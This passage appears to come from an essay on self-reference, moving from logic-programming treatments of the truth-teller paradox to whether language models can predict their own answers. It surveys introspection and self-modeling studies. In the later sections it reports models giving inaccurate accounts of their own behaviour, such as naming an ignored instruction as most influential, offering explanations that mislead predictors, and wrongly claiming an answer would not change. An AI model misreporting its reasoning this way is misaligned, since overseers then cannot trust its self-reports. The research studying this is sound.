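Keith Clark's **completion** treats the rules for p as a complete definition, so "p if p" becomes "p if and only if p". Its models correspond to the fixed points where *x* and *y* are equal. These are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so there are two models, as there are for the truth-teller.

**Kripke–Kleene semantics.** Melvin Fitting starts from (0, 1) and applies the function until nothing changes. It returns (0, 1) immediately, so p is undefined.

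**Stable models.** Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz use a candidate answer only to evaluate conditions containing "not". They then build up the true statements from nothing, and call the candidate stable if the result matches it. The truth-teller contains no "not", so *x* starts at 0 and stays there, and the only stable answer is that p is false.

**Well-founded semantics.** Allen Van Gelder and colleagues start from (0, 1), as Fitting does, but they rebuild both numbers from 0 at each step. The new *x* comes from the old *y*, and the new *y* from the old *x*. Both come out as 0, so p is false.

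The last two methods make p false because they require support to start from something outside the loop. An example shows why programmers want this. Suppose a program says that a town is reachable if it is the capital or has a road to a reachable town. Two towns, neither of them the capital, are connected by road only to each other. Clark's completion allows a model in which both are reachable, each because the other is. The stable and well-founded methods correctly make both unreachable.

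The view that the truth-teller is false because nothing makes it true treats it in the same way. This is a reasonable convention for programs, because a programmer intends the rules to list every way a statement can become true. A defender of the view would have to show that ordinary talk about truth has the same convention.

That view also had trouble with the no-no pair, as the program versions of the liar and the no-no pair help to explain.

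| Method | p if p | p if not p | p if not q; q if not p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's completion | two models | no model | two models |
| Kripke–Kleene | undefined | undefined | both undefined |
| Stable models | p false | no model | two models |
| Well-founded | p false | undefined | both undefined |

The stable and well-founded methods make p false only when the loop contains no "not". In the last column, stable models let us choose which of p and q is true, and the well-founded method assigns no value to either. Requiring outside support therefore settles the truth-teller's loop but not the no-no pair.

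### One loop under different rules

Here is what each set of rules returns for a claim that is supported only by itself.

| Rules | Result for the loop | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| T-schema with two truth values | true or false | left to choice |
| Kripke's least fixed point | no truth value | undefined |
| Provability that meets Löb's conditions | provable | settled true |
| Henkin's "provable*", applied to S | refutable | settled false |
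| Smullyan's type 4 reasoner, after the islander's remark | he believes P | settled in favour of P |
| Moore's stable expansions | he believes P or has no opinion | left to choice |
| Konolige's moderate and strong conditions | he has no opinion | settled against believing P |
| Clark's completion | true or false | left to choice |
| Kripke–Kleene semantics | no truth value | undefined |
| Stable models and well-founded semantics | false | settled false |

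## Where an AI's prediction of its own answer resembles the truth-teller and where it does not

When someone asks an AI system about itself, the question may have the structure of the truth-teller, the liar or an ordinary sentence about snow. The wording doesn't reliably show which, so we have to look at what determines the correct answer.

| Subject of the question | Example | What settles the correct answer | Similar sentence |
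|---|---|---|---|
| The system's answer to a different prompt | "If I asked you for the capital of Australia, would you say Canberra?" | what the system does with that prompt | "Snow is white" |
| This very answer, self-supporting | "Will your answer to this question be yes?" | the answer itself | the truth-teller |
| This very answer, self-defeating | "Will your answer to this question be no?" | the answer itself, reversed | the liar |
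| A copy that is predicting this system | "Will your copy answer yes?", put to both copies | the copy's answer | C and D, each of which says that the other is true |
| An event that the answer influences | "Will this bank fail this week?" | the bank's finances and the depositors' reaction | Jones's claim about Nixon |

The question about Canberra asks for an ordinary forecast, which we can check by giving the system the other prompt. If the system chooses its words partly at random, the question has to be about a particular run or about how often it says Canberra. The same check works when the other prompt is the running example, as in "If someone asked you, 'Will your answer to this question be yes?', would you say yes?" Only the inner question is circular, so we can check the answer to the outer one by asking the inner one separately. We can't check the truth-teller this way, because if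 it has no truth value, neither does "The truth-teller is true."

When an AI predicts an outside event, which answers are self-consistent can depend on how people react to the prediction. Suppose the AI is asked whether a bank will fail. If the bank is already bankrupt, "yes" is correct whatever the AI says. If depositors would believe either answer and their reaction would make it true, both answers are self-consistent. If a "yes" would lead the government to rescue the bank and a "no" would let it fail, neither answer is self-consistent.

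In a human example from Reaber's *Rational Feedback*, you are about to ask a classmate, Laila, on a date, and you think she can tell from your manner whether you expect her to accept. If she will say yes exactly when you expect her to, you will be right whether or not you expect a yes. If she will say yes exactly when you don't expect her to, you can't be right.

### Copies that predict each other

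If we ask two copies of a system, A and B, about each other's answers, the wording determines which pairs of answers are correct.

| Question to A | Question to B | Pairs in which both are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Will B answer yes? | Will A answer yes? | both yes, or both no |
| Will B answer no? | Will A answer no? | A yes and B no, or A no and B yes |
| Will B answer yes? | Will A answer no? | none |

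The middle row has the structure of the no-no pair, M and N, so both copies are right only in the two cases where one answers yes and the other no. But if the copies have the same weights (the numbers set by training), use no randomness and receive the same words, "Will your copy answer no?", they will give the same answer and both be wrong. If both say yes, each is wrong because the other did not say no. If both say no, each is wrong because the other did.

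Philosophers could only argue about whether M and N should have the same truth value, but the two copies must give the same answer because the same causes produce both answers. If each copy tossed a fair coin instead, they would both be right half the time.

### Gaifman's two prophets

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, compares forecasts with the truth-teller and the liar. In his example, Clive wants to borrow $1,000 from his friend Eve. She will lend it unless an expert advises against it, and she counts as an expert anyone who has made at least five predictions and been right at least 80% of the time.

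Cassandra, who has been right seven times out of eight, warns that Clive won't repay the money. She also predicts that Eve will lend it to him anyway. Gaifman's other prophet, Jonah, gives advice and predicts that the listener will take it. Gaifman gives no figures for Jonah, but a record of seven out of nine produces the effect he describes.

| Adviser and prediction | Record before | Eve's choice | Record after | Does her rule now tell her to refuse? |
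|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra: Eve will lend | 7 of 8 (88%) | refuse | 7 of 9 (78%) | no |
| Cassandra: Eve will lend | 7 of 8 (88%) | lend | 8 of 9 (89%) | yes |
| Jonah: Eve will refuse | 7 of 9 (78%) | refuse | 8 of 10 (80%) | yes |
| Jonah: Eve will refuse | 7 of 9 (78%) | lend | 7 of 10 (70%) | no |

With Cassandra, Eve will regret whatever she does, but with Jonah, either choice turns out to be the one her rule recommends. Gaifman compares the relation between Cassandra and Jonah to that between the liar and the truth-teller.

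His solution is that Eve can't use an adviser's opinion to guide her choice and also use that choice as evidence of the adviser's reliability. She should therefore judge both prophets by their records before she chooses. By that standard Cassandra is an expert and Jonah isn't, so Eve refuses the loan in Cassandra's case and grants it in Jonah's.

The solution works because Eve still has grounds for choosing when she ignores the forecast of her own choice. In the running example, if the predictor ignores the forecast of its own answer, nothing remains that bears on whether yes or no is correct.

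Gaifman's prophets predict what someone else will do. Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) briefly considers Bob, a man who is very good at predicting his own actions and inclined to do the opposite of what he predicts. Bob is a human version of the self-defeating question. Askell likens the general problem to other puzzles of self-reference, such as the barber paradox and the halting problem. Neither Gaifman nor Askell discusses an AI predicting its own words, so we need to check how far the comparison applies.

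### A predictor that simulates itself

Gaifman thinks the truth-teller is as faulty as the liar, because evaluating it never ends. A predictor can get into the same loop if it tries to find its answer by fully simulating itself. The simulated predictor has the same question, so it starts its own simulation, and so on, and none of them ever gives an answer. By contrast, a system that simulates itself naming the capital of Australia will finish, because the simulated system only has to name a city.

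More computing power doesn't help the predictor. Gaifman describes someone who has chosen a criterion for deciding between two options and is slowly working out which one meets it. A friend who calculates faster tells him which option he will choose, and he sensibly believes her. She can do this because his criterion already determines the result. A faster friend couldn't do the same for the predictor, because its calculation would have no result to report.

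A programmer could limit the number of nested simulations and give the innermost one a default answer, such as "no". If the question were "Will your answer to this question be yes?", each level would then find that the level below outputs "no", and would output "no" too. The forecast would be correct, but it would be "no" rather than "yes" only because of the default.

Computer scientists have also defined an ideal device that answers such questions without simulating anything. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes an oracle that we can ask whether a program will return 1 with a probability greater than some number, even if the program itself consults the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. Here are three programs that cause trouble for an ordinary predictor:

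- **A program that asks whether it will return 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite.** *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows that the only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes exactly half the time.
- **A program that asks the same question and does what the oracle says.** There are now three consistent solutions. The oracle can always say yes, always say no, or toss a fair coin.
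- **A program that simulates itself forever and never returns anything.** In the definition in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), the number the oracle works with must be at least the probability that the program returns 1, and at most one minus the probability that it returns 0. Both probabilities are zero here, so any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.

A consistent oracle always exists, so there is always some way to answer the liar-like program. For the other two programs, the definition leaves the answer open, so whoever specifies the oracle has to choose.

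A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't get stuck in an endless regress of simulating itself. It doesn't run a full copy of itself before it replies, so it must predict its answer by some shortcut, and only experiments on real models can show what that shortcut is.

### An answer is an event

If the predictor answers yes to the running example, it in effect says, "My answer is yes." This sentence describes the production of a certain word and doesn't contain the word "true". We can understand it without first knowing whether it is true, and we don't need a theory of truth to check it, because we can read the answer. Gaifman makes the same point about his prophets. Unlike the truth-teller and the liar, their predictions are ordinary statements with ordinary truth conditions, and the difficulty arises only for the person making the choice.

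A slightly different question, "Will your answer to this question be *correct*?", does reproduce the truth-teller. If the predictor says yes, it has said that its answer is correct, and we could consistently agree or disagree. Reading the answer doesn't help us decide. If it says no, it has said that its answer is not correct, which is a liar sentence. The problem remains after the predictor has answered, unlike in the running example.

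The yes in the running example is more like "I am speaking now" than the truth-teller, because "I am speaking now" is true whenever anyone says it aloud. The self-defeating question corresponds to "I am not speaking now", an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* takes from D. J. O'Connor. L. Jonathan Cohen called a statement that its own utterance falsifies a pragmatic paradox. Such a statement need not be contradictory, since the speaker is often silent and other people can then truly say so.

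Similarly, an observer who knows the system's habits can correctly predict its answer to "Will your answer to this question be no?", but the system itself must answer wrongly. Gaifman compares this kind of position to a puzzle about G. E. Moore. Anyone else can say, "There is a finch in the garden, but Moore does not believe it", but Moore can't say this coherently.

### Does the answer rest on nothing?

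The similarities between the running example and the truth-teller suggest the following argument.

1. Whichever answer the system gives will be correct.
2. No fact from before the answer determines which one is correct.
3. An answer can rest only on facts that determine which answer is correct.
4. So the system's answer rests on nothing.

The first premise is true of the yes/no question, though not always of the bank.

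The second premise is false as it stands. The weights, the prompt and any random numbers used in choosing words together determine which answer the system gives, and therefore which prediction is correct. An engineer with all of these could run the system in advance and find out. But none of them would have made the other answer wrong if the system had given it. No such test is possible for the truth-teller, because no process outside the sentence produces its truth value.

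The third premise does not distinguish between the causes, evidence and justification that an answer might rest on. These are hard to separate when a system forecasts rain because of a satellite image. The image indicates that rain is coming, makes "yes" the better answer, and helps cause the system to say yes. In the running example, however, the three are separate.

| What the answer might rest on | What this means | The running example |
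|---|---|---|
| Cause | what produces the answer | the weights, the prompt and any random numbers |
| Evidence | what indicates which answer the system will give | for example, a record of its past answers |
| Justification | what makes one answer better to give than the other | accuracy provides none |

The AI's answer has an ordinary causal history, which goes back through its weights to its training. Only what makes the answer correct is circular. Eldridge-Smith's *Paradoxes and Hypodoxes of Time Travel* gives an example of something without an ordinary history. A time traveller visits Shakespeare and leaves behind a book of his plays, which Shakespeare copies out and publishes. The story is consistent, but nobody ever composed the plays. Eldridge-Smith compares it to the truth-teller and calls it historically ungrounded.

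The cause of an AI's answer may still be a poor explanation of why it said yes rather than no. If two runs differ only in their random numbers, those numbers explain why the answers differ, but they have nothing to do with the question.

Suppose the system has said yes in 90 of its last 100 runs. An engineer betting on the next answer should bet on yes. But if the system reads this record, it doesn't learn that no would be a mistake, because if it says no, it will be right. The record will then be 90 yeses in 101 runs.

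Under Gaifman's principle of acyclicity, the system could not treat a forecast of its own choice as a reason for that choice. A person's reasons for choosing something may refer to the thing chosen, but not to the act of choosing it. (He makes an exception for choices meant to show someone something, such as meeting a friend at the airport so that she knows you came.) Gaifman accepts that people can estimate how they will decide about a job offer, but he interprets them as having handed the decision to a partner who goes by feel and whose habits they know. A system that simply follows its record would be doing something similar.

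Having always settled on a particular self-consistent belief does not seem to make it reasonable to hold that belief again. Reaber finds the opposite view tempting, because someone with that record may reasonably expect to settle on the belief again, and may then hold it. But by the same argument, a long record of unreasonable beliefs would justify another one, which seems wrong.

Accuracy can't justify choosing one answer over the other, as Gaifman's "Rational Man" puzzle illustrates. Adam may take either one box containing $10 or two such boxes, and a trustworthy man promises him another $100 if he acts rationally. Adam takes both boxes and rightly expects the bonus. But the bonus gives him no extra reason to take the second box. If opening it cost $11, paying would be irrational and would lose him the bonus.

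Adam knows what to do because $20 is better than $10. The predictor is like Adam choosing between two empty boxes. It can count on the reward for being right whichever answer it predicts, and it has no other reason to prefer one.

The conclusion is therefore false if it means that the answer has no cause or that nobody could have evidence about it. The system does lack a reason to give that answer rather than the other one. This also differs from the truth-teller's problem, because the predictor's answer has a truth value, whereas the truth-teller seems to lack one, or at least to lack anything that would settle it.

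### Velleman's epistemic freedom

David Velleman calls this position epistemic freedom, the freedom to affirm any one of several incompatible propositions without risk of being wrong (*Epistemic freedom*, 1989). He thinks people often have this freedom about what they are going to do. According to Holton's lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Velleman regards an intention as a belief that one will do something as a result of having that very belief. If I can make either "I will go" or "I will stay" true by believing it, I will be right whichever I believe.

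Velleman distinguishes two ways the future might be open. It is causally open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature don't determine what will happen. It is epistemically open if they don't determine how we must describe the future to be correct. He thinks that we mistake epistemic openness for causal openness when we feel free, and that epistemic openness is compatible with determinism.

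A predictor without randomness fits this description. Its answer is causally settled before it starts to reply, but the other answer would also have been right if it had given it. These facts are consistent because "It will say yes" and "If it said no, it would be right" can both be true.

We can ask whether Velleman's principle is a good rule for an AI system's answers without assuming that the system has beliefs. His theory concerns beliefs, but Willard-Kyle reports in *Against the Doctrine of Infallibility* that Velleman first states the principle for speech. He holds that people are entitled to say what would not be false if they said it.

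### Is it enough that the answer will be right?

Willard-Kyle describes an example that seems to support Velleman. A friendly demon guarantees that a coin will land whichever way you believe it will. You have no evidence for heads or tails. Normally you should then suspend judgment, but here that would mean missing out on a true belief, since either belief would be true if you held it. So it seems you may believe either.

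Opponents reply that beliefs should respond to evidence, and that your belief about the coin doesn't respond to any. Velleman thinks they are generalising from ordinary cases, where our beliefs don't affect the facts. He asks why rules meant to help us reach the truth would forbid a belief that would be true. Reaber leans towards Velleman because he can't see what truth-related value the opponents' rule would promote in these cases. He admits that neither side has offered many arguments.

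The disagreement is partly about what a believer should aim at. The demon's offer is a good one if we aim to end up with true beliefs, but it doesn't help if we aim to believe only what is already true. Willard-Kyle credits this distinction to Gregory Antill, whose dissertation, *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief* (2016), is about propositions whose truth depends on whether we believe them. Fernandes's *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (2016) raises a similar worry, that Velleman and others let people form beliefs about their own decisions without any constraint from evidence.

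Willard-Kyle's own objection doesn't rely on this. Suppose you have good reason to believe that it is noon, and you consider adding the belief "It is irrational for me to believe that it is noon". Some philosophers think that believing a belief to be irrational is enough to make it so. If they are right, your new belief is guaranteed to be true. But you clearly shouldn't adopt it, because it would make your first belief irrational when you have no evidence against that belief. For those who doubt that a belief becomes irrational so easily, Willard-Kyle offers a weaker version, in which the new belief is only that something is at least slightly wrong with the old one.

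This shows that a belief can be guaranteed true and still be unacceptable. It doesn't show that all self-fulfilling beliefs are bad, and Willard-Kyle agrees that we seem free to believe either heads or tails. His objection doesn't rule out yes or no in the running example, because neither would damage the system's other answers. But "It would be right" is still an incomplete defence of either answer, and it gives no reason to prefer yes to no, since it applies to both.

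### Knowing what one is about to do

So far, the predictor has no evidence that favours one answer. But people often say what they will do without the usual kind of evidence, and we don't find this mysterious. Reaber cites Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 claim that when we act intentionally, we know what we are doing without having to observe it. He suggests that if we can also act intentionally on the spur of the moment, this knowledge must arise just as spontaneously.

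In Anscombe's best-known example, a man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought. The detective needs evidence about what the man does, while the shopper needs reasons to buy the things on his list.

Some of a system's statements about itself can work like the shopper's list. If a user has asked for replies in French, that request is good grounds for the statement "My next answer will be in French", even if the system has never used French before. In the running example, the list and the purchase are the same word, so they can't fail to match. Following Anscombe's distinction, though, we should still look for a reason to say yes rather than evidence that the system will say it.

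The LessWrong post *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?* considers the argument that believing I will go to the beach causes me to decide to go, which makes the belief true. According to the post, this is circular only if beliefs come before decisions. If I decide first, my belief about what I will do reports the decision. An AI predicting its own answer could likewise choose an answer by some rule and then report it. The prediction would no longer be circular, and we could ask whether the rule was a good one.

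Reaber's story of the King's Advisor shows where a reason to make one prediction rather than another might come from. Every morning, the king of Mars sends a captive the case history of a different prisoner. The king finds out how confident the captive is that the prisoner will be executed, then has the prisoner executed with that probability, so the captive's confidence always matches the real chance. Reaber thinks the captive might eventually come to see himself as deciding the prisoner's fate, but leaves open whether this would be accurate.

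If the case history shows that the prisoner is innocent, he has an excellent reason to be confident that he will live. His innocence is not evidence about what the king would otherwise have done, and it doesn't make a forecast that he will live more accurate than a forecast that he will die. In the running example, nothing good or bad follows from answering yes or no. A developer could still supply a reason by writing a rule that the system should answer no whenever both answers would be correct. The rule would justify answering no, but if the system broke it and answered yes, its prediction would still be correct.

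## What language models' predictions of themselves rest on

To find out what shortcut a language model uses to predict its own answers, researchers ask it how it would respond to another prompt, then give it that prompt and compare its response with the prediction. As with the question about the capital of Australia, a right answer exists before the model makes its prediction, so the prediction can be wrong. If the prediction is right, the model may have some access to its own workings, or it may have relied on general knowledge of how language models behave or on cues in the prompt.

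### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these explanations by testing whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. A model with private access to its own tendencies should have this advantage.

One example gives a model the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asks for the second character of the response it would produce. A model that would respond "Fuji" should say "u". The question is about a feature of the response because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the rest of the question and just complete the sentence. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

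At first the models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 30,000 questions about their own behaviour, and trained other models on the same facts for comparison. Here is how often two of the models were right on kinds of prompt left out of the training.

| Predictor | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
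|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, although GPT-4o was more capable. GPT-4o stopped getting better at predicting Llama after about 10,000 examples, so more examples didn't close the gap. For the older GPT-3.5, the self-prediction advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

In a second experiment, the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself was trained on 1,000 answers from another company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its behaviour, but the training included no examples of predictions about the new behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old answers, so this is the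 best evidence here that self-predictions follow behaviour. Still, almost two-thirds of the predictions on these prompts were wrong.

The trained models also learned something about their own randomness, although their training examples contained only the most likely answers. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter of its answer 70% of the time. On a task like this, training on its own behaviour cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while the rival model's error was 21.3.

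The ability was narrow. Models failed to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would back down when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5% of the time. The training also did not clearly improve a model's ability to coordinate with copies of itself.

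Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate itself on a small scale. While processing the question, it may work out the word it would produce ("Fuji") and then that word's second letter. This would explain the failures with long responses, which a model can't work out before it starts to write. They did not test the suggestion directly.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways. A model might have an advantage in predicting itself just because no other model is as similar to it. A fairer comparison would use nearly identical models, so their 21 open models included some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

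They measured each model's preference between two sentences, only one of them grammatical, in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences:

log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the other measure, they asked the model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and recorded the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies. They presented the sentences in both orders and averaged the results, because models may favour whichever option comes first. If a model can consult its own preferences, its replies should match its own direct measure better than they match a nearly identical model's.

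The more similar two models were, the better one's replies matched the other's direct measure, and a model's replies matched its own measure no better than this similarity would predict. The two measures often disagreed even within one model, although both usually picked the grammatical sentence. A similar experiment on predicting the next word also found no evidence of special access.

Binder and colleagues' models predicted themselves poorly until they were trained to do so. Song and colleagues did no such training, so their result doesn't refute Binder and colleagues. But neither study trained a very similar model to predict the first model's answers, which would be needed to show that a model's advantage in predicting itself comes from access to its own internal states rather than from similarity between the predictor and the model it predicts.

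A more recent experiment weakens the case for access. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained small open models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect either their own answers or another model's. A Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Another pair of models did show an advantage for self-prediction on the same task, so the advantage is inconsistent. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success depends at least as much on the predictor's general ability as on whether it is predicting itself.

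### Predictions that follow something else

Without special training, models often predict what a reasonable system might do instead of what they do. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, gave 15 models three tests:

- **Associations.** The model listed five words that it associated with a target word. In a separate session, it had to say which words from another list had been among them. The best model, o4-mini, was right 63% of the time.
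- **Refusals.** The model predicted whether it would answer each of about 1,000 requests, some of them harmful. It then received the request, and in a third session it judged whether its reply had been an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions were right only 32% of the time.
- **Difficulty.** The model ranked four exam questions by how hard they would be for it. Larger models ordered about 70% of the pairs correctly, and models that reason at length before answering did no better than models that don't.

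In the association test, every model claimed too many words from a set of plausible associations, most of which it hadn't listed. In the refusal test, nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting a refusal and then answering. Both patterns would make sense if the models were judging which words go together and which requests a careful assistant should decline.

Ezra and colleagues compare the scores with the 50% expected from guessing. That baseline is too low for the association test, because a predictor that always said "not on my list" would have been right more than half the time.

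Zeng and colleagues correct for this problem by subtracting the result of a dummy predictor, which uses how often a model behaves in each way but ignores the particular question. A score of 0 means the model does no better than the dummy, and 1 is the maximum. Across nine kinds of task, the best of 18 models scored 0.147.

Even capable models sometimes mispredict their own answers. On a school arithmetic problem, adding a short misleading statement changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer in all ten. When asked whether the addition would change their answers, both models answered no.

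In another example, a prompt asked Claude Opus 4.7 how many hours two people would take to finish a jigsaw puzzle, and told it to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. It ignored that instruction and gave the correct answer, 1 hour, all five times. Asked which part of the prompt had most influenced its answer, it chose the instruction it had ignored, apparently because that part looked most influential. Deleting that instruction changed none of the five answers, while deleting the request for an answer in hours changed all of them.

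Training on this kind of self-prediction question improved the overall scores of all three families of open models that Zeng and colleagues tried. But the comparison between Qwen and Llama suggests that much of what a model learns from this training is about language models in general.

### Changing an answer the model can't see

A model may be able to use information about its answers without being able to report it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested this with the Second Chance Game. A model answers a multiple-choice question. Later it sees the question again with its earlier answer hidden, and is told, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. To succeed, it has to work out what that answer was and avoid it.

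The instruction resembles the self-defeating question in telling the model not to give the answer it would give, but it creates no contradiction because that answer comes from an earlier session.

Models may also change their answers simply because the prompt is different. For comparison, Ackerman told them that their response had been lost in transmission and asked them to choose again. His measure of success was

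(change rate in the game − change rate after the neutral message) / (1 − change rate after the neutral message)

For example, a model that changed 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 60% in the game would score 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Perfect self-prediction would score 1. Most recent models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

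A model could also raise its score by picking at random, picking an option it considers implausible, or adding noise to its choice. Ackerman checked for these strategies in the models that report probabilities. If a model deliberately avoids its old answer, it should usually move to the option it previously ranked second. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games, four models were tested on two sets of questions. When they changed their answers, they moved to their former second choice between 43.5% and 73.1% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the other three options.

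Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both sets of questions. The interim report was more cautious, suggesting that all but one model might be using another strategy. A model could also reason that whoever answered the question probably chose the most tempting option, and avoid that option. It would then need to know which wrong answers are tempting, but nothing about itself in particular.

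Ackerman's other experiment, the Delegate Game, lets a model either answer a question or pass it to a teammate. Many models were more likely to delegate questions they had been unsure about earlier, even after he controlled for obvious signs of difficulty such as length. This suggests that they have some internal signal of confidence. But their choices often depended as much or more on how difficult the question appeared, and some cues misled them. For example, several models delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

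### Explanations and borrowed examples

The most favourable recent evidence concerns what models say about their reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for decisions about cases such as whether a patient has heart disease, along with explanations. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a similar case, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. They used 7,000 pairs of cases and measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

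(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rose from 80% to 86%, the gain would be 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to about 37%, so their explanations contained information about how they would behave.

To find out whether this information was special to the model, they replaced its explanation with one from a different model that had reached the same decision. The model's own explanations produced larger gains, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The advantage was small but consistent, and stronger models did not close the gap. However, the replacement explanations came from other model families, so Song and colleagues' objection applies again. An explanation from a nearly identical model might have been just as useful.

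The explanations were also sometimes badly misleading. GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer.

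A second model made all the predictions in this study. The study therefore shows that a model's explanations can help another model predict it, but it does not show whether the model uses the same information when it predicts itself.

*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, a paper submitted to a 2026 workshop, argues that accuracy alone can't show what a self-report is based on. It distinguishes "grounded" reports, which vary with the model's internal state, from "prompt-bound" reports, which depend only on the prompt. (This use of "grounded" is unrelated to Kripke's.) Any pattern of reports that tracking the internal state would produce could also come from some prompt-bound mechanism. Telling the two apart requires changing the state and the prompt separately, each while keeping the other fixed.

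The experiment altered the internal activity of three small open models so that their replies became joyful, angry, fearful or calm. Each model, unaltered, then had to predict what it would say under, for example, the "joy" alteration. Some prompts included sample answers produced under the wrong alteration, such as "anger". All three models' predictions moved towards the wrong samples. The shift was largest for Llama, at about 14% of the greatest possible distance. It mostly disappeared when the model first had to label the samples correctly, and returned for two of the three models when the label was false.

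The effect was modest, and the test is hard because the unaltered model is not in the state it has to describe. The prompt may be its only source of information about that state. But a model predicting its answer to another prompt is in a similar position, since it hasn't produced that answer yet.

### A test for the self-supporting question

None of these studies includes the question "Will your answer to this question be yes?", so their results may not apply to it. A model might predict its response about Mount Fuji by working out that response, but here the response it would have to work out is the prediction itself. Accuracy scores would also be useless, because a model is correct whether it answers yes or no.

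What a researcher can measure is how far the answer moves when nothing relevant has changed. The test would vary three things:

- **Wording.** "Are you about to answer yes?" asks the same thing as the original question. ("Will your answer be no?" does not, because it is the self-defeating question.)
- **Option order.** The prompt ends with "Answer yes or no" in half the versions and "Answer no or yes" in the other half. Song and colleagues averaged over the two orders to remove their effect, but here the effect is one of the things to measure.
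- **Sampling seed.** The seed fixes the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words. Each version would run many times with different seeds, because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, a model can give different outputs and explanations for identical inputs. One run is therefore weak evidence.

Let *p* be the share of yes answers to one version of the prompt, and let *m* be the average of *p* over all versions. The overall variation in the answers then splits into two parts:

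*m*(1 − *m*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p* across versions

The first part is the variation that remains when the prompt stays the same, so it comes from the seed. The second comes from differences between the prompts. Here are four invented results for two wordings, each with both option orders.

| Wording 1, "yes or no" | Wording 1, "no or yes" | Wording 2, "yes or no" | Wording 2, "no or yes" | Part from seed | Part from prompt | What produces the answer |
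|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% yes | 100% yes | 100% yes | 100% yes | 0 | 0 | a stable default |
| 100% yes | 0% yes | 100% yes | 0% yes | 0 | 0.25 | the option order |
| 100% yes | 100% yes | 0% yes | 0% yes | 0 | 0.25 | the wording |
| 50% yes | 50% yes | 50% yes | 50% yes | 0.25 | 0 | the random numbers |

Real results would be mixtures of these. The last three rows have the same overall share of yes answers, so reporting only that share would hide the difference between them. The test can identify what causes an answer, but not a reason to prefer it.

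Models' answers to ordinary questions also change. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, when models chose to answer a question themselves, their answers differed from their earlier ones nearly 30% of the time, although nothing in the game called for a change. Zeng and colleagues found that rewording their questions changed the average score by at most 0.020, but an average can stay steady even when many individual answers change in opposite directions. The same variations should therefore also be applied to questions with known answers, for comparison. The results would suggest that the self-supporting question is unusually unstable only if its answers changed more than the answers to those questions.

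A second comparison would be the bare instruction "Say yes or no." If a model says yes equally often in both cases, and option order affects its answers in the same way, then the model is probably just choosing a word, and asking for a prediction adds nothing.

Researchers would also need to check that the model understands that the question is about its own reply. The only correct answer to "Will your answer to this question have more than three letters?" is no, and the only correct answer to "Will your answer to this question have fewer than four letters?" is yes. A model that answers yes to both may just be biased toward yes.

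If the answer were a stable default, the next step would be to find its source. With open models, a researcher could compare the version trained only to predict text with the version later trained as an assistant. Measuring the probabilities of "yes" and "no" would be better than collecting written replies, because Zeng and colleagues found that the text-predicting versions often failed to follow the required format. If only the assistant version reliably gave "yes" the higher probability, the later training would be the likely source.

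A model could have a stable default answer without knowing what it is. To test whether it knows, one could ask it in a separate session, "If someone asked you, 'Will your answer to this question be yes?', would you say yes?" The model can get this outer question wrong, so its prediction can be compared with another model's prediction of it, as Binder and colleagues did. If the other model predicted the default equally well, the default would probably be a common habit of language models. If the model predicted its own default better than even a nearly identical model did, that would be evidence that it has access to its own tendencies.

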